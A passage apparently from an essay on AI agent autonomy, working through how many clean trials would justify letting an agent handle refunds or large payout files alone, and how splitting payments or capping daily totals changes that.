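clean trials. For a $200 refund and an acceptable average loss of $1, it needs 600, or three days' work at 200 a day. For a $500,000 payout file and an acceptable average loss of $500, it needs 3,000 files. At one file per working day, that takes about 12 years.

No company will run that trial, and the agent would change many times before it ended. Jarmak concludes that when failures are rare and serious enough, even a spotless record for an action can't justify giving the agent wider autonomy over it. Taneja and Weber's system likewise never lets an agent perform 13 of the system's 33 classes of action alone, which in effect sets a fixed limit on the agent's autonomy.

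The company can reduce L instead. Suppose it splits each day's payments into 25 files of $20,000 and accepts the same proportional loss, $20 per file. It still needs 3,000 clean files, but at 25 a day that takes 120 working days. This works only if the files can fail independently. If the agent prepares all 25 from one spreadsheet, a single misread column can still send the whole $500,000 to the wrong accounts, and the trial gains only one independent observation a day. The company would need separate sources for the files, or a cap on the daily total that stops the remaining files once the first few are wrong.
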